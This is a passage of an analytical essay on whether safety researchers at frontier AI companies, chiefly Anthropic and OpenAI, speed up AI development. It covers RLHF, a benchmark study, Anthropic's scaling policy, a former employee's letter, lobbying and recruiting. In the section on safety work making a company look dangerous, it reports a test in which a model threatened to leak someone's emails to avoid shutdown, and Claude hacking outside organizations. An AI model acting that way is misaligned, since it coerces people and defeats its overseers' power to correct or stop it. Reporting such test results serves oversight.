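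Christiano also doubted that a week's acceleration in those years did much harm. Few people were working to reduce AI risk in 2018, so a lost week meant little lost useful work, and an early shock like ChatGPT might even have helped by getting people's attention. He thought that if AI companies held back RLHF, people would underestimate their models for longer and then invest more suddenly. This defense is harder to test than his estimates, because it depends on how much good work the extra attention produced.

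Christiano thinks safety researchers' work on training large language models is a stronger objection to their record than their work on RLHF, and the evidence supports him. Scaling GPT-3 gave OpenAI a more capable model, and safety-minded staff pushed to do it faster than some colleagues wanted. RLHF mainly made that capability easier to use and sell.

### When safety scores measure capability

RLHF also makes progress on safety hard to measure, because people tend to prefer the answers of a more capable model. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how closely common safety benchmarks track general capability. The title refers to presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

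They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of these tests that best separated the models. This combination explained 71 percent of the variation in the scores, and they used it as each model's capability score. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, then calculated the correlation between the rankings, where 100 percent means the same order and zero means no relationship.

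Ren and colleagues treated a correlation below 40 percent as low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. Two popular measures of alignment with human preferences scored about as high:

| Benchmark | How it works | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MT-Bench | Language models grade answers to 80 questions | 78.7% | 79.8% |
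| Chatbot Arena | Users vote for the better of two anonymous answers | 62.1% | 61.5% |

A company could therefore raise its score on either measure by training a larger model, without doing any safety research. Many other safety benchmarks also correlated strongly with capability. Ren and colleagues found it hard to predict which ones would, so they want researchers who design a safety benchmark to report this correlation.

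The study shows that more capable models score higher on many safety benchmarks. It does not directly measure capability spillover, in which safety work makes models more capable. To measure the spillover from RLHF, researchers would have to train the same model with and without it and compare the results on a range of tasks. A safety benchmark can still be useful when its scores correlate highly with capability. More capable models may be less likely to misunderstand a doctor's question, for example, which would make them safer even if nobody had worked on safety to achieve it.

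The sample is also small, at 26 models, so the true correlation for Chatbot Arena could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 80 percent. The low end would count as a low correlation by the study's own standard. The figure for MT-Bench is more certain, with a range of about 57 to 90 percent. Even these ranges assume that the models are independent, but several belong to the same families, such as Llama and Mistral. All 26 models date from 2024 or earlier, before companies built models that reason at length and act on their own for hours. Researchers would need to repeat the study on current models, with tests of deception and resistance to oversight, to learn whether today's safety scores have the same problem.

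## Safety-minded companies and the pace of competition

Anthropic's founders took the inside strategy further than anyone else by leaving OpenAI, where they had scaled up GPT-3, and building a rival company. People worried about AI have set Anthropic's goals from the beginning, so its record is the largest test of whether such a company makes competitors more careful or just faster.

Competitive acceleration occurs when one company's progress leads its rivals to develop faster. Its effect on when AGI arrives depends on how the rivals respond. If OpenAI responds to a new Claude model by cutting short the testing of a finished model, customers get that model earlier, but OpenAI's next training run doesn't start any sooner. If OpenAI instead raises more money and buys more chips, its next model also arrives earlier, and AGI may too.

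### Why Anthropic builds frontier models

Anthropic's argument has three premises: safety research needs frontier models, a company at the frontier can set norms for the others, and a careful leader is better than a careless one.

In *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic gave several reasons for the first premise. Some of the worst dangers may appear only in systems close to human level. Methods such as constitutional AI and debate work only with large models. Researchers also need to see how a safety technique changes as models grow, and if future models turn out to be very dangerous, they will probably need one to study before they can convince anyone of the danger. Paul Christiano's experience at OpenAI supports this premise, since most of his planned successors to RLHF did not work well on GPT-3.

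Researchers can study a frontier model without building one. Outside evaluators such as METR now do some of this work inside AI companies. That access was much rarer when Anthropic began in 2021, so the premise that safety researchers must build frontier models to study them was stronger then than it is today.

The second premise, which Amodei calls the "race to the top", is that Anthropic raises the standard for the industry by showing that a company can build AI responsibly. In an October 2026 reply to a critic, reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wrote that this works far better if the company setting the example is at the frontier.

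Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down, according to Sukheja's *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies why*. Amodei says that after a few candidates have done this, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, but he named neither the practices nor the companies.

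The third premise, that the leader must be careful, is the only one that requires Anthropic to lead. A company could do useful safety research with a model some months behind the best, and it could influence others from a strong second place. But Anthropic said in September 2026 that "you can't do safety from second place". As it relies more on the third premise, its plans become more like those of any other competitor.

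Whether the bargain is worth it depends on how hard alignment is. Anthropic considered three possibilities in 2023. If existing techniques are almost enough, speeding up AI mostly brings its benefits sooner. If alignment takes a large but feasible effort, Anthropic's main contribution would be to find safe training methods and spread them. If alignment is practically impossible, its job would be to prove this and warn others. Anthropic wrote that it should act as if the worst case might be true until it had enough evidence against it. Competitive acceleration would do the most harm in that case, because no amount of safety research at the frontier would make up for it.

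### How the stated aims changed

Shaya Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, described three stages in Anthropic's strategy. At first the company was unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it. Eventually it came to favor progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors.

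The main source for the first stage is Zarkesh, who joined in October 2024, more than three years after the founding, so he must have learned of it from others. Amodei has described a related doubt, though it was about releasing a model Anthropic had already trained. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company held back the first Claude in 2022 partly because it wasn't sure it wanted to "kick off a race".

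Anthropic's documents support the second stage better. In 2023 the company wrote that it generally did not publish capabilities research because it did not want to speed up progress. It also said it must make every effort to keep safety-motivated research from accelerating the deployment of dangerous technology. But in the same passage it warned against being so cautious that the most careful researchers only ever worked with models far behind the frontier. It never promised to stay behind its rivals. Keeping research methods secret is also a limited form of restraint, because rivals can learn a lot about what is possible by using a company's products.

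The third stage is the most contested. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a mocking article about Amodei's November essay, quotes him as calling full recursive self-improvement "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". By "full" he meant that a model builds its successor without human involvement. Anthropic already practices a more limited version under human supervision. By the company's own measure, Claude "led" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February.

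METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to WPXI, METR attributed much of the increase to help from AI itself. Anthropic has therefore moved quickly toward automating its research, whatever its leaders think of the end point. Zarkesh also claims that people at the company came to see this as good rather than unavoidable, but that claim rests on his account.

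### What version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy changed

In March 2023 Anthropic said it would soon commit to developing models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards. It made that commitment in September 2023 in its responsible scaling policy, which required the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, whatever its rivals did.

Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies instead on published plans for improving safeguards and regular reports on the risks of Anthropic's models.

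Anthropic's argument for the change follows from its third premise. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told Time that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop on its own if competitors kept racing ahead. In his October reply, Amodei defended the new policy, saying it gives Anthropic the flexibility it needs.

The old promise applied even if Anthropic would lose its position by pausing, whereas the new one applies when the company can pause and still be ahead, which is when pausing harms it least. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic may seldom have a lead it considers significant. But if the company would have broken the old promise under pressure, that promise could have given outsiders false confidence.

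Anthropic still delayed pretraining its next model that November. The delay shows that the company can hold back without a binding commitment, but outsiders can no longer predict from its rules when it will do so again.

Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, objects to a second change. In a complaint that Mowshowitz reprints, he says Anthropic added a weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding rules about how the company uses models internally. Amodei's 14-day waiting rule now covers part of that gap, though Anthropic could presumably change the rule just as it changed the policy.

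### Zarkesh's letter

Zarkesh published his letter on November 26, 2026, about three months after leaving Anthropic. He had done reinforcement learning research to teach Claude to operate a computer, and later led a research infrastructure team, so he was also judging his own work. He left partly because he was no longer confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better off. Hundreds of conversations with employees of other labs, safety researchers and journalists have since strengthened that doubt.

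Zarkesh thinks the trouble began with a sincere belief. If Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good, an altruistic employee has a strong reason to keep it ahead, and can more easily justify giving up a safety principle that threatens its lead. Zarkesh was disturbed by how much it took for Anthropic to make a decision that risked falling behind. His examples include the pause commitment and "zero data retention", an arrangement under which Anthropic keeps no record of what business customers send to Claude. Keeping records presumably makes misuse easier to detect. Anthropic decided to end the arrangement, then reversed the decision.

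Zarkesh says Anthropic has significantly accelerated the race through three channels.

There is good evidence that Anthropic has pushed the frontier itself. Calvin's complaints include an in-house chip team, deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy use of that power to speed up research. Amodei answers that these are ordinary business and predate his September call for a slower pace. They are ordinary for a frontier company, but Zarkesh objects to having one more such company in the race. How much Anthropic added to the race depends on whether its researchers and investors would otherwise have gone to OpenAI or Google.

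Anthropic's models may speed up Chinese AI development through distillation, in which a developer trains a model to imitate the answers of a stronger one. This can be much cheaper than reproducing the original research. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Chinese labs had used thousands of fraudulent accounts to distill Claude. The company refuses to sell to companies based in China and supports restrictions on exporting chips there. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* describes new, highly restricted computing clusters meant to make its model designs harder to steal. The clusters don't prevent distillation, which needs only the model's answers. Chinese developers could also learn from OpenAI's models, so Anthropic is responsible only for what they gained from having Claude as well.

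The claim that Anthropic pressed OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement is the hardest to test, because both companies had their own reasons to automate research. But Anthropic may have increased the pressure even by being open. When it reports that Claude leads a quarter of its research, it usefully warns governments but also gives competitors a figure to beat.

Zarkesh does not quantify any of these effects, and he had little opportunity to observe decisions at OpenAI or Google. His account of attitudes inside Anthropic is therefore stronger evidence than his judgment of the company's effect on rivals.

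### Distrust between the labs

Zarkesh worries even more about cooperation. He thinks Anthropic's "dogmatic and hawkish" views of its competitors and China have held back agreements within the United States and between countries. Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier by its distrust of others who might lead, so it has an incentive to keep thinking badly of them. If Sam Altman turned out to share many of its concerns, Anthropic would find its own acceleration harder to defend.

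Zarkesh's main example is OpenAI's publication of its models' perplexity scores as a basis for shared limits. He calls it a "true olive branch" because OpenAI had no assurance that others would reciprocate. He admits that OpenAI may expect perplexity limits to favor it over competitors. But every proposal will favor some companies over others, and even outside evaluators will have to make judgment calls, so a company that trusts nobody else could always find a reasonable objection. Zarkesh fears Anthropic might pass up a good agreement this way without realizing that its own interests had influenced its decision.

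EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) reports that he also found Amodei's brief reference to the OpenAI disclosure dismissive. He argued that Anthropic cannot easily set an example for companies it has alienated. This is an objection to the race to the top, which depends on rivals' willingness to learn from Anthropic.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, a summary of Business Insider's coverage, Zarkesh acknowledges that the distrust has historical reasons and says OpenAI's approach to some risks once frightened him too. He now thinks he was too cynical about Altman. He wants Altman and Amodei to spend more time talking, and he urges his former colleagues to talk to more people outside Anthropic.

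Recent events partly support his argument. Amodei and Altman have publicly agreed on slowing down, and Altman quickly promised to match Anthropic's offer to outside evaluators, so they have cooperated in some ways despite their poor relations. But their companies have not agreed on a shared limit on training, which matters most to Zarkesh.

He also praises Anthropic's precedents for safety and transparency, its alignment research, its work with politicians and its efforts to make people aware of AI's risks. He counts its embedded evaluators, its pretraining delay and its transfer of capabilities researchers to safety as meaningful sacrifices. He believes that Amodei cares deeply about the world and that Anthropic is in an extraordinary position to do good.

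Neither EconoTimes nor IT之家 includes a reply from Anthropic. The closest is Amodei's earlier reply to Calvin, which listed safety measures that had hurt the company commercially. He cited the Mythos delay, the refusal to sell to Chinese companies, strict filters against biological weapons, a dispute with the US Department of War, and a gift of 5 percent of the company's stock to a public benefit fund. Amodei thought these far outweighed the actions on Calvin's list, though he admitted that Anthropic could have handled some of those actions better. Mowshowitz agrees that the measures were costly but thinks that in several cases other considerations forced Anthropic to take them.

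The reply defends Anthropic against a charge of insincerity that Zarkesh does not make. A company that makes real sacrifices can still speed up its rivals.

### Would OpenAI have moved more slowly without Anthropic?

In an online exchange that began in 2023, a critic of Anthropic tried to estimate the effect that Zarkesh does not measure. The critic guessed that in about nine months Anthropic had caused two significant product features that would not otherwise have appeared, and had brought advanced AI three to five months closer. The critic based most of this estimate on a belief that OpenAI had released both ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier because Anthropic existed.

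The critic reasoned that very few companies were then close to the frontier and that Google was not yet a serious competitor in products. Without Anthropic, in this view, OpenAI could have stayed with ChatGPT for longer and then released GPT-4 without rushing to add features. Instead, it had to respond to a version of Claude that could read 100,000 tokens at once, about the length of a novel.

A more sympathetic writer thought Anthropic's effect was small, because plenty of other companies would have put pressure on OpenAI anyway. The writer also argued that releasing a product earlier is not the same as reaching AGI earlier. In this view, the companies already active in 2022 had enough money to work at nearly full speed between ChatGPT and GPT-4, and GPT-4 would have been just as impressive if the public had never seen ChatGPT. The earlier release also got policymakers' attention sooner,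 which could lead to earlier regulation.

Some evidence supports the critic's view of ChatGPT. The Atlantic reported in November 2023 that OpenAI released ChatGPT quickly partly because it had heard about a chatbot from Anthropic. If the report is correct, Anthropic helped start a race even though it was holding Claude back to avoid doing so.

The two also disagreed about whether a head start grows over time. The critic thought three months was a minimum, because early success attracts money and talent, and AI then helps to build more AI. The other writer saw no reason for the gain to grow. If ChatGPT came three months early and each later advance took as long as before, AGI would also come three months early. It would come even earlier only if the new money shortened the later steps, and the gain would shrink if a later step had to wait for something ChatGPT did not affect, such as the completion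 of a chip factory.

ChatGPT's effect on the pace of AGI development therefore depends largely on whether GPT-4 would soon have set off the same investment boom without it, as Christiano thought likely. The sympathetic writer guessed that investors respond partly to dramatic releases and partly to how capable the best models are. If so, the critic's estimate of three to five months looks high for the effect on AGI.

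This writer had worried more about acceleration in mid-2022 and thought the additional harm had fallen after ChatGPT's release. That view was reasonable when Anthropic was trying to catch up, but it is less reassuring in 2026, when Anthropic has the money and models to force its rivals to respond.

### Have rivals copied the caution too?

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks within about a year of Anthropic's, as the race to the top would predict. But by 2026 all three companies had weakened or dropped the most demanding part of these frameworks, their pledges to pause unilaterally.

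Embedded evaluators are a clearer case of direct influence, because Altman explicitly promised to match Anthropic. OpenAI's agreements gave the evaluators less access than Anthropic's did, but this may still be better than what OpenAI would have done alone.

Anthropic's alignment research is more likely to help even if the company doesn't win the race to AGI. Other developers can use published work on detecting deception, interpretability, and model organisms whether or not they trust Anthropic. This is a stronger reason for a safety-minded company to have access to strong models than for it to have the strongest ones.

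Amodei does not think voluntary examples are enough. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Glenn Lockwood quotes on his website, he wrote that competition would make it increasingly hard for companies to focus on the risk of AI acting on its own. He believes "the only solution is legislation".

In the 2023 exchange, the critic predicted that a careful lab would oppose any law that substantially slowed it down, because it needs investors and talent. The sympathetic writer thought this was far from obvious, since big companies sometimes support rules that slow their whole industry. Anthropic's record since then partly supports both views.

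Anthropic backed SB 53, a California law on AI transparency, when regulation was unpopular, and Amodei says the company argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he complained that political institutions were far too slow to keep up with AI. His November proposal for a mandatory waiting period before new models help build their successors would also slow his own company.

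But Calvin objected that the draft federal bill leaked in October appeared to prevent states from blocking dangerous deployments. He thought it also set a very high bar for the federal government to block development or deployment. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said the draft turned months-old proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices, and the ideas in Amodei's September essay were too new to include. Mowshowitz answered that a company that circulates a bill is telling Congress what it wants. The November proposal suggests that Anthropic later wanted more than the draft contained, or that the criticism changed its mind.

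In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) is unsure whether the prospect of a less careful competitor can justify building a technology that threatens everyone. But he is confident that anyone who builds it for that reason must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. He thinks Amodei falls short even in how he talks about the danger. In September the television interviewer Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he believed AI could kill all humans. Soares says Amodei instead discussed whether Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had just resigned, was mainly worried about Anthropic. According to Soares, the closest Amodei came to an answer was saying that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high".

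In 2023 Anthropic said it would sound the alarm if alignment proved intractable. Its chief executive's warnings carry more weight because he runs a frontier company, but this benefit of building Claude shrinks if he plays down the danger to an audience of millions.

### Safe Superintelligence and the nonprofit alternative

After leaving OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever also founded a company, Safe Superintelligence, with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024. They said a safe superintelligence would be its only product, and that they would advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead.

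Safe Superintelligence has no chatbot to sell, so it puts little pressure on its rivals to release products sooner. It still competes with them for chips and researchers. Investors valued it at $32 billion in 2025, before it had released anything, which may have encouraged others to fund similar companies. It has published little research, so outsiders cannot tell whether its safety work is ahead.

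Other former OpenAI safety researchers founded organizations that do not compete to build AGI. Paul Christiano started the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, in 2021. Beth Barnes joined him there and built the evaluation team that became METR. Anthropic's founders had decided they needed their own frontier lab, but five years after that decision, METR's researchers were studying Anthropic's models and internal data without having trained a frontier model.

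## What safety teams do for a company's reputation and recruiting

A safety team can also affect the pace of AI development by changing what outsiders think of its employer. A company that looks responsible may find it easier to hire engineers, win customers and persuade politicians not to regulate it. Some critics think this is the main thing safety staff do for a frontier company, whatever the staff intend.

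### Perceived safety and actual safety

Remmelt Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, argued that a safety researcher does harm on average by working at OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind. He helped run AI Safety Camp, a program for people entering the field, so he was not hostile to safety research in general. His argument has five premises:

1. Safety researchers at these companies can do little for actual safety. Engineers are making general-purpose models more complex, and connecting them to more of the outside world, faster than anyone can find ways to contain them.
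2. Safety work does make the models look safer. It fixes faults that users notice and lets the company say it is working toward a system that will be safe in every respect.
3. A company needs staff, customers, investors and regulators to put up with what it does, and they are less likely to resist if they think it is careful.
4. A reputation for safety attracts idealistic engineers, who then make the models more capable.
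5. Restricting what companies build would reduce the danger far more than trying to make ever larger models safe.

If all five are true, safety researchers weaken support for the restrictions that would work, and AI development goes faster as a result.

Remmelt compared AI with medical devices and aircraft, whose makers decide what a machine is for and who will use it before they try to make it safe. He would welcome safety staff who narrowed the uses of AI models in the same way, but he doubted that company leaders would let them. He also argued that the companies depend heavily on others, citing DeepMind's $649 million loss in 2019 as the kind of pressure that led it to sell itself to Google. DeepMind clearly needed outside money, but a loss in 2019 cannot explain a sale made in 2014.

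### What if the companies had no safety staff?

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who replied to the post, agreed that the conclusion would follow if safety teams did much more for perceived safety than for actual safety. As a made-up example, suppose a company without a safety team has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a team would reduce that to 9.5 percent. But without the team, there is a chance *p* that the public becomes alarmed enough to demand rules that cut the risk to 5 percent, which makes the overall risk 10 − 5*p* percent. The team therefore lowers the overall risk only if *p* is below 10 percent.

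Cotton-Barratt thought safety teams did more for actual safety than Remmelt did. He argued that imperfect methods might work long enough to get important safety research out of AI systems, and that worried staff could influence their colleagues. He also doubted that investors and regulators could tell a good safety team from a mediocre one, so a weaker team would hardly make a company look less safe. Remmelt called this a fair argument.

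How much one more hire improves a company's reputation matters a lot to a safety researcher deciding whether to take a job there. A company gets much of the reputational benefit from having a safety team at all, so the fiftieth good researcher adds to safety without making the company look much better. A famous researcher has more reason to worry about improving the company's image, because the company can advertise their name.

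Another commenter, Derek Shiller, asked whether it would be better if nobody at the three companies worked on safety. Remmelt said he would rather the companies left near-ceremonial posts empty and told the public they were scaling recklessly, though he did not expect them to. That concession seriously weakens his argument, because a company without safety researchers would probably still have a public relations department, and its product engineers would still fix the faults that customers complained about. It would mainly lose the people who look for less visible dangers.

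Shiller thought even a ceremonial post could be useful. The person in it could watch what the company was doing, eat lunch with capabilities researchers, record concerns in writing, and already be there if the company's politics changed. They could also blow the whistle, which Remmelt called the crux. If some employees exposed bad practices, he would have some hope that safety staff did more good than harm. He was thinking of present harms, such as using copyrighted work without permission and underpaying data workers. Daniel Kokotajlo, Jacob Coxon and others have since given public warnings that partly meet his test, although these were mostly about future catastrophes.

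### When safety work makes a company look dangerous

Cotton-Barratt also suggested that safety staff who monitor what models can do might make a company look less safe, and this has happened several times. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* describes a June 2025 New York Times essay in which Dario Amodei reported that, in one of Anthropic's tests, its latest model had threatened to make someone's private emails public to avoid being shut down. Amodei used such findings to argue against a ten-year freeze on state regulation of AI.

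Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 had a larger effect. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in the policy debate after the company disclosed the model's hacking abilities. Trump administration officials had spent months dismissing worries about AI and national security. That June, the government suspended Anthropic's best models for nearly three weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. These events are evidence against the idea that safety work mainly calms regulators.

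Remmelt thought a team that watches for dangerous capabilities is "great marketing", because it implies that the company's models are very powerful. A warning from such a team can attract a customer who wants the strongest model, but it can also alarm a senator.

Companies sometimes play down their safety problems. Nathan Calvin, in a list of complaints about Anthropic that Mowshowitz reprints, says the company wrote to Congress about Claude's hacking of outside organizations. In the letter, Anthropic described the incidents as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of the tests, not as evidence that Claude had bad goals. Anthropic later retreated from the letter, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled it better.

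The evidence on recruiting is also mixed. Anthropic's reputation for safety attracted Coxon, the kind of recruit Remmelt had in mind. But he came from OpenAI, which lost an employee when Anthropic gained one. A company's reputation speeds up the whole field only if it attracts people who would otherwise have worked on something else, or if the company makes better use of its recruits than another AI company would. Idealistic recruits can also cause trouble for their employer. Coxon soon quit and publicly criticized both companies, and the share of Anthropic's staff who signed "Pacing the Frontier" was about three times the share at OpenAI.

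### Did concern about AI risk become respectable?

Some early supporters of safety work at frontier companies hoped it would make the idea that AI is dangerous more respectable. This was part of Open Philanthropy's reasoning for its 2017 grant to OpenAI. By May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Senior scientists at the companies signed too, including Ilya Sutskever and DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg.

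Politicians were receptive to the AI safety movement at first. Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*, writes that the movement influenced President Biden's executive orders on AI, which required companies to tell the government when they trained models above a certain size.

The Trump administration was less welcoming. Albergotti reported that White House officials resented Anthropic's lobbying and its hiring of former Biden staff. *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* quotes a leaked draft that described the suspicion of catastrophic risk behind California's AI law as "purely speculative". The draft attributed such laws to a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy", meaning that supporters used fear to get rules that suited them. Company scientists are more open to this charge than academics because their employers might profit from rules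 that smaller rivals could not afford to follow.

By late 2026, company researchers could keep their jobs after saying publicly that AI might kill everyone, as Evan Hubinger did at Anthropic. President Trump still dismissed calls for a slowdown as "negative forces". Voters seem to have been more concerned. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll from that month's elections in which more than half of voters said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. The poll doesn't measure how many fear extinction, because people also object to data centers for local reasons.

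It is hard to accuse the people who build frontier models of not understanding the technology, so company scientists probably helped make the concern respectable, though not with everyone. Prominent academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also helped by giving similar warnings, and the Hugging Face attack made the danger easier to imagine.

### The 80,000 Hours job board

80,000 Hours runs a job board for people who want to work on what it considers the world's most pressing problems. In May 2023 Remmelt complained to its staff that the board listed jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic under AI safety, including some in IT support and product management. The board described its jobs as "handpicked" and did not warn applicants about the companies' records. 80,000 Hours removed one of the engineering jobs he had flagged. He published the complaint in February 2024.

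Benjamin Hilton replied that 80,000 Hours did not think safety research at the labs was harmful overall, and thought even a job outside safety could be the best next step for some readers. His colleague Conor Barnes said the job board's company descriptions had linked to the nonprofit's article on working at AI labs, but the links had accidentally disappeared a few weeks earlier. He restored them and removed an Anthropic job for a "prompt engineer and librarian". Remmelt had wanted a caution in the listings themselves, because many readers would apply without reading the article.

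In July 2024 Raymond Arnold, who works on the forum LessWrong, asked 80,000 Hours to remove all OpenAI jobs from its job board. The board had already cut its OpenAI listings to jobs directly in safety or information security. By then OpenAI had closed its Superalignment team without giving it the computing power it had been promised, and the public had learned that OpenAI pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticize the company. Barnes replied for 80,000 Hours that he too had lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to safety, but that listing a job did not mean endorsing the employer. He argued that preventing the theft of a model would be good for the world even if OpenAI was reckless.

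That is a good defense of the individual jobs but a weaker answer to the worry about reputation, because a reader who finds OpenAI on an idealistic nonprofit's job board may still take the listing as approval. 80,000 Hours' online career advice in March 2026 warned readers against most jobs at frontier companies, which was consistent with the narrower listings.

### Where safety trainees go to work

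Training programs also supply people to the companies. One of the largest is MATS, which pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. In 2025 its co-director Ryan Kidd reported that about 80 percent of the people who had finished the program before that year were still working on AI safety. About 10 percent were working on AI capabilities, only around half a dozen of them at a frontier company. He based these figures mainly on LinkedIn profiles and personal websites.

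Of those still in safety, about a third worked at nonprofits and a little over a quarter at for-profit organizations, which included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and smaller firms. Most of the others worked in universities, in government or independently. At most, then, about a fifth of all the program's graduates were doing safety work at frontier companies.

MATS therefore does not seem to have sent many people into capabilities research at frontier companies. But it was reporting on its own graduates, and some jobs that count as safety also improve products. The figures also leave out engineers who never took a safety course but preferred the company that seemed most responsible, and Remmelt's argument about recruiting depends more on these engineers.

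### Anthropic's draft federal bill

Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Politico published in October 2026, was a direct test of the claim that a reputation for safety helps a company avoid regulation. The draft would have required the largest developers to test their models, publish safety plans, accept outside evaluation and report serious incidents. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework behind it covered only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion.

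In return, states would have lost the power to make their own rules on these subjects, including outside evaluation. This would have overridden most of New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said it preferred federal rules but that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". The draft left state laws on child safety and civil rights alone (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

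Wiblin and Calvin both objected that a clause in the draft bill seemed meant to stop states from halting a dangerous model. But Wiblin points out that the clause was not connected to the part of the bill that overrode state law, so states would have kept the power to halt a model under that draft.

The federal government could have blocked a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could have asked a court to block a model.

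Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, collected many of the objections, and Mowshowitz later reprinted Anthony Cimino's defense of the draft on Anthropic's behalf:

| Subject | Objection | Anthropic's defense |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State laws | Anthropic said in June that Congress should override states only with a law at least as strong as its own proposals, and the draft was weaker (Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act) | Any override should be narrow and bring a stronger national standard, and the company would revise the wording |
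| Blocking a model | Courts would find it harder to stop a dangerous model than under existing law (Nathan Calvin) | The power could be abused, so courts should apply a meaningful standard |
| Size of the harm | A model that might kill a few people would not qualify, nor would one used for fraud (Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026)) | The figures came from California law, and companies would still be liable for smaller harms |
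| Evaluators | Without government licenses, they would compete to offer the labs the easiest audits (Charlie Bullock) | The company was working on stricter requirements |

Bullock still called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said other frontier labs had done less. He said Anthropic's draft gave auditors better access to information than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July, but gave the government much less power to write detailed rules or shut down a model in an emergency. Cimino said the draft let a court stop a company from using a dangerous model internally, which Mowshowitz considered a big improvement on earlier rules.

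Anthropic had some reason to fear a government with broad emergency powers. The Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and suspended its models months later. Wiblin sympathized, but suggested letting state attorneys general bring cases to the same court. A judge would still have to approve any order, and a single commerce secretary could no longer prevent action by doing nothing.

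The timing made Anthropic's draft look worse. Mowshowitz feared that Congress would pass something like it after the November elections but before the new members took their seats. Democrats then won both houses. The FRONTIER Act would also have limited state laws, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors announced a change on November 19 that would let more protective state laws survive. If Congress had adopted Anthropic's draft in October, states would have lost powers that they now had a better chance of keeping.

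The episode partly supports the claim about regulation. Cimino said federal policymakers had wanted to see what Anthropic's proposals would look like as a bill, so the company had influence over people working on the problem. A weak bill from a company known for safety could have persuaded some of them that it was enough. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) notes that Anthropic had long justified leading in AI partly by the influence it would gain in Washington. He thought it had used that influence to put its business interests first.

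But Anthropic's reputation also made the reaction harsher, because safety advocates expected more from it. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described the company as on the defensive. Within four days of the leak, Anthropic had promised to rewrite part of the draft. The company had also taken the opposite side in 2025, angering the White House by lobbying against a federal bill to stop states from regulating AI. The draft has not become law, so it has not yet weakened any rule.

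Anthropic gets a hearing in Congress partly because of its reputation and partly because it lobbies. Mother Jones reports that the company spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

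## What working at a company does to safety researchers' judgement

The inside strategy depends on safety researchers keeping their judgement after they join a company. A worried researcher who gradually adopts the views of the company's leaders will stop pressing for change and may reassure outsiders who ought to be alarmed.

Four things could make a company's safety researchers seem less worried about AI risk. Companies may hire and keep people who worry less, which is a selection effect. Salaries and shares may give employees a reason to think well of their employer. Colleagues' opinions may gradually weaken their own. And confidentiality agreements may stop them from saying what they think. Of these, only money and social pressure would change what people believe, though selection and confidentiality can also make a workforce look content.

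### Which way the influence runs

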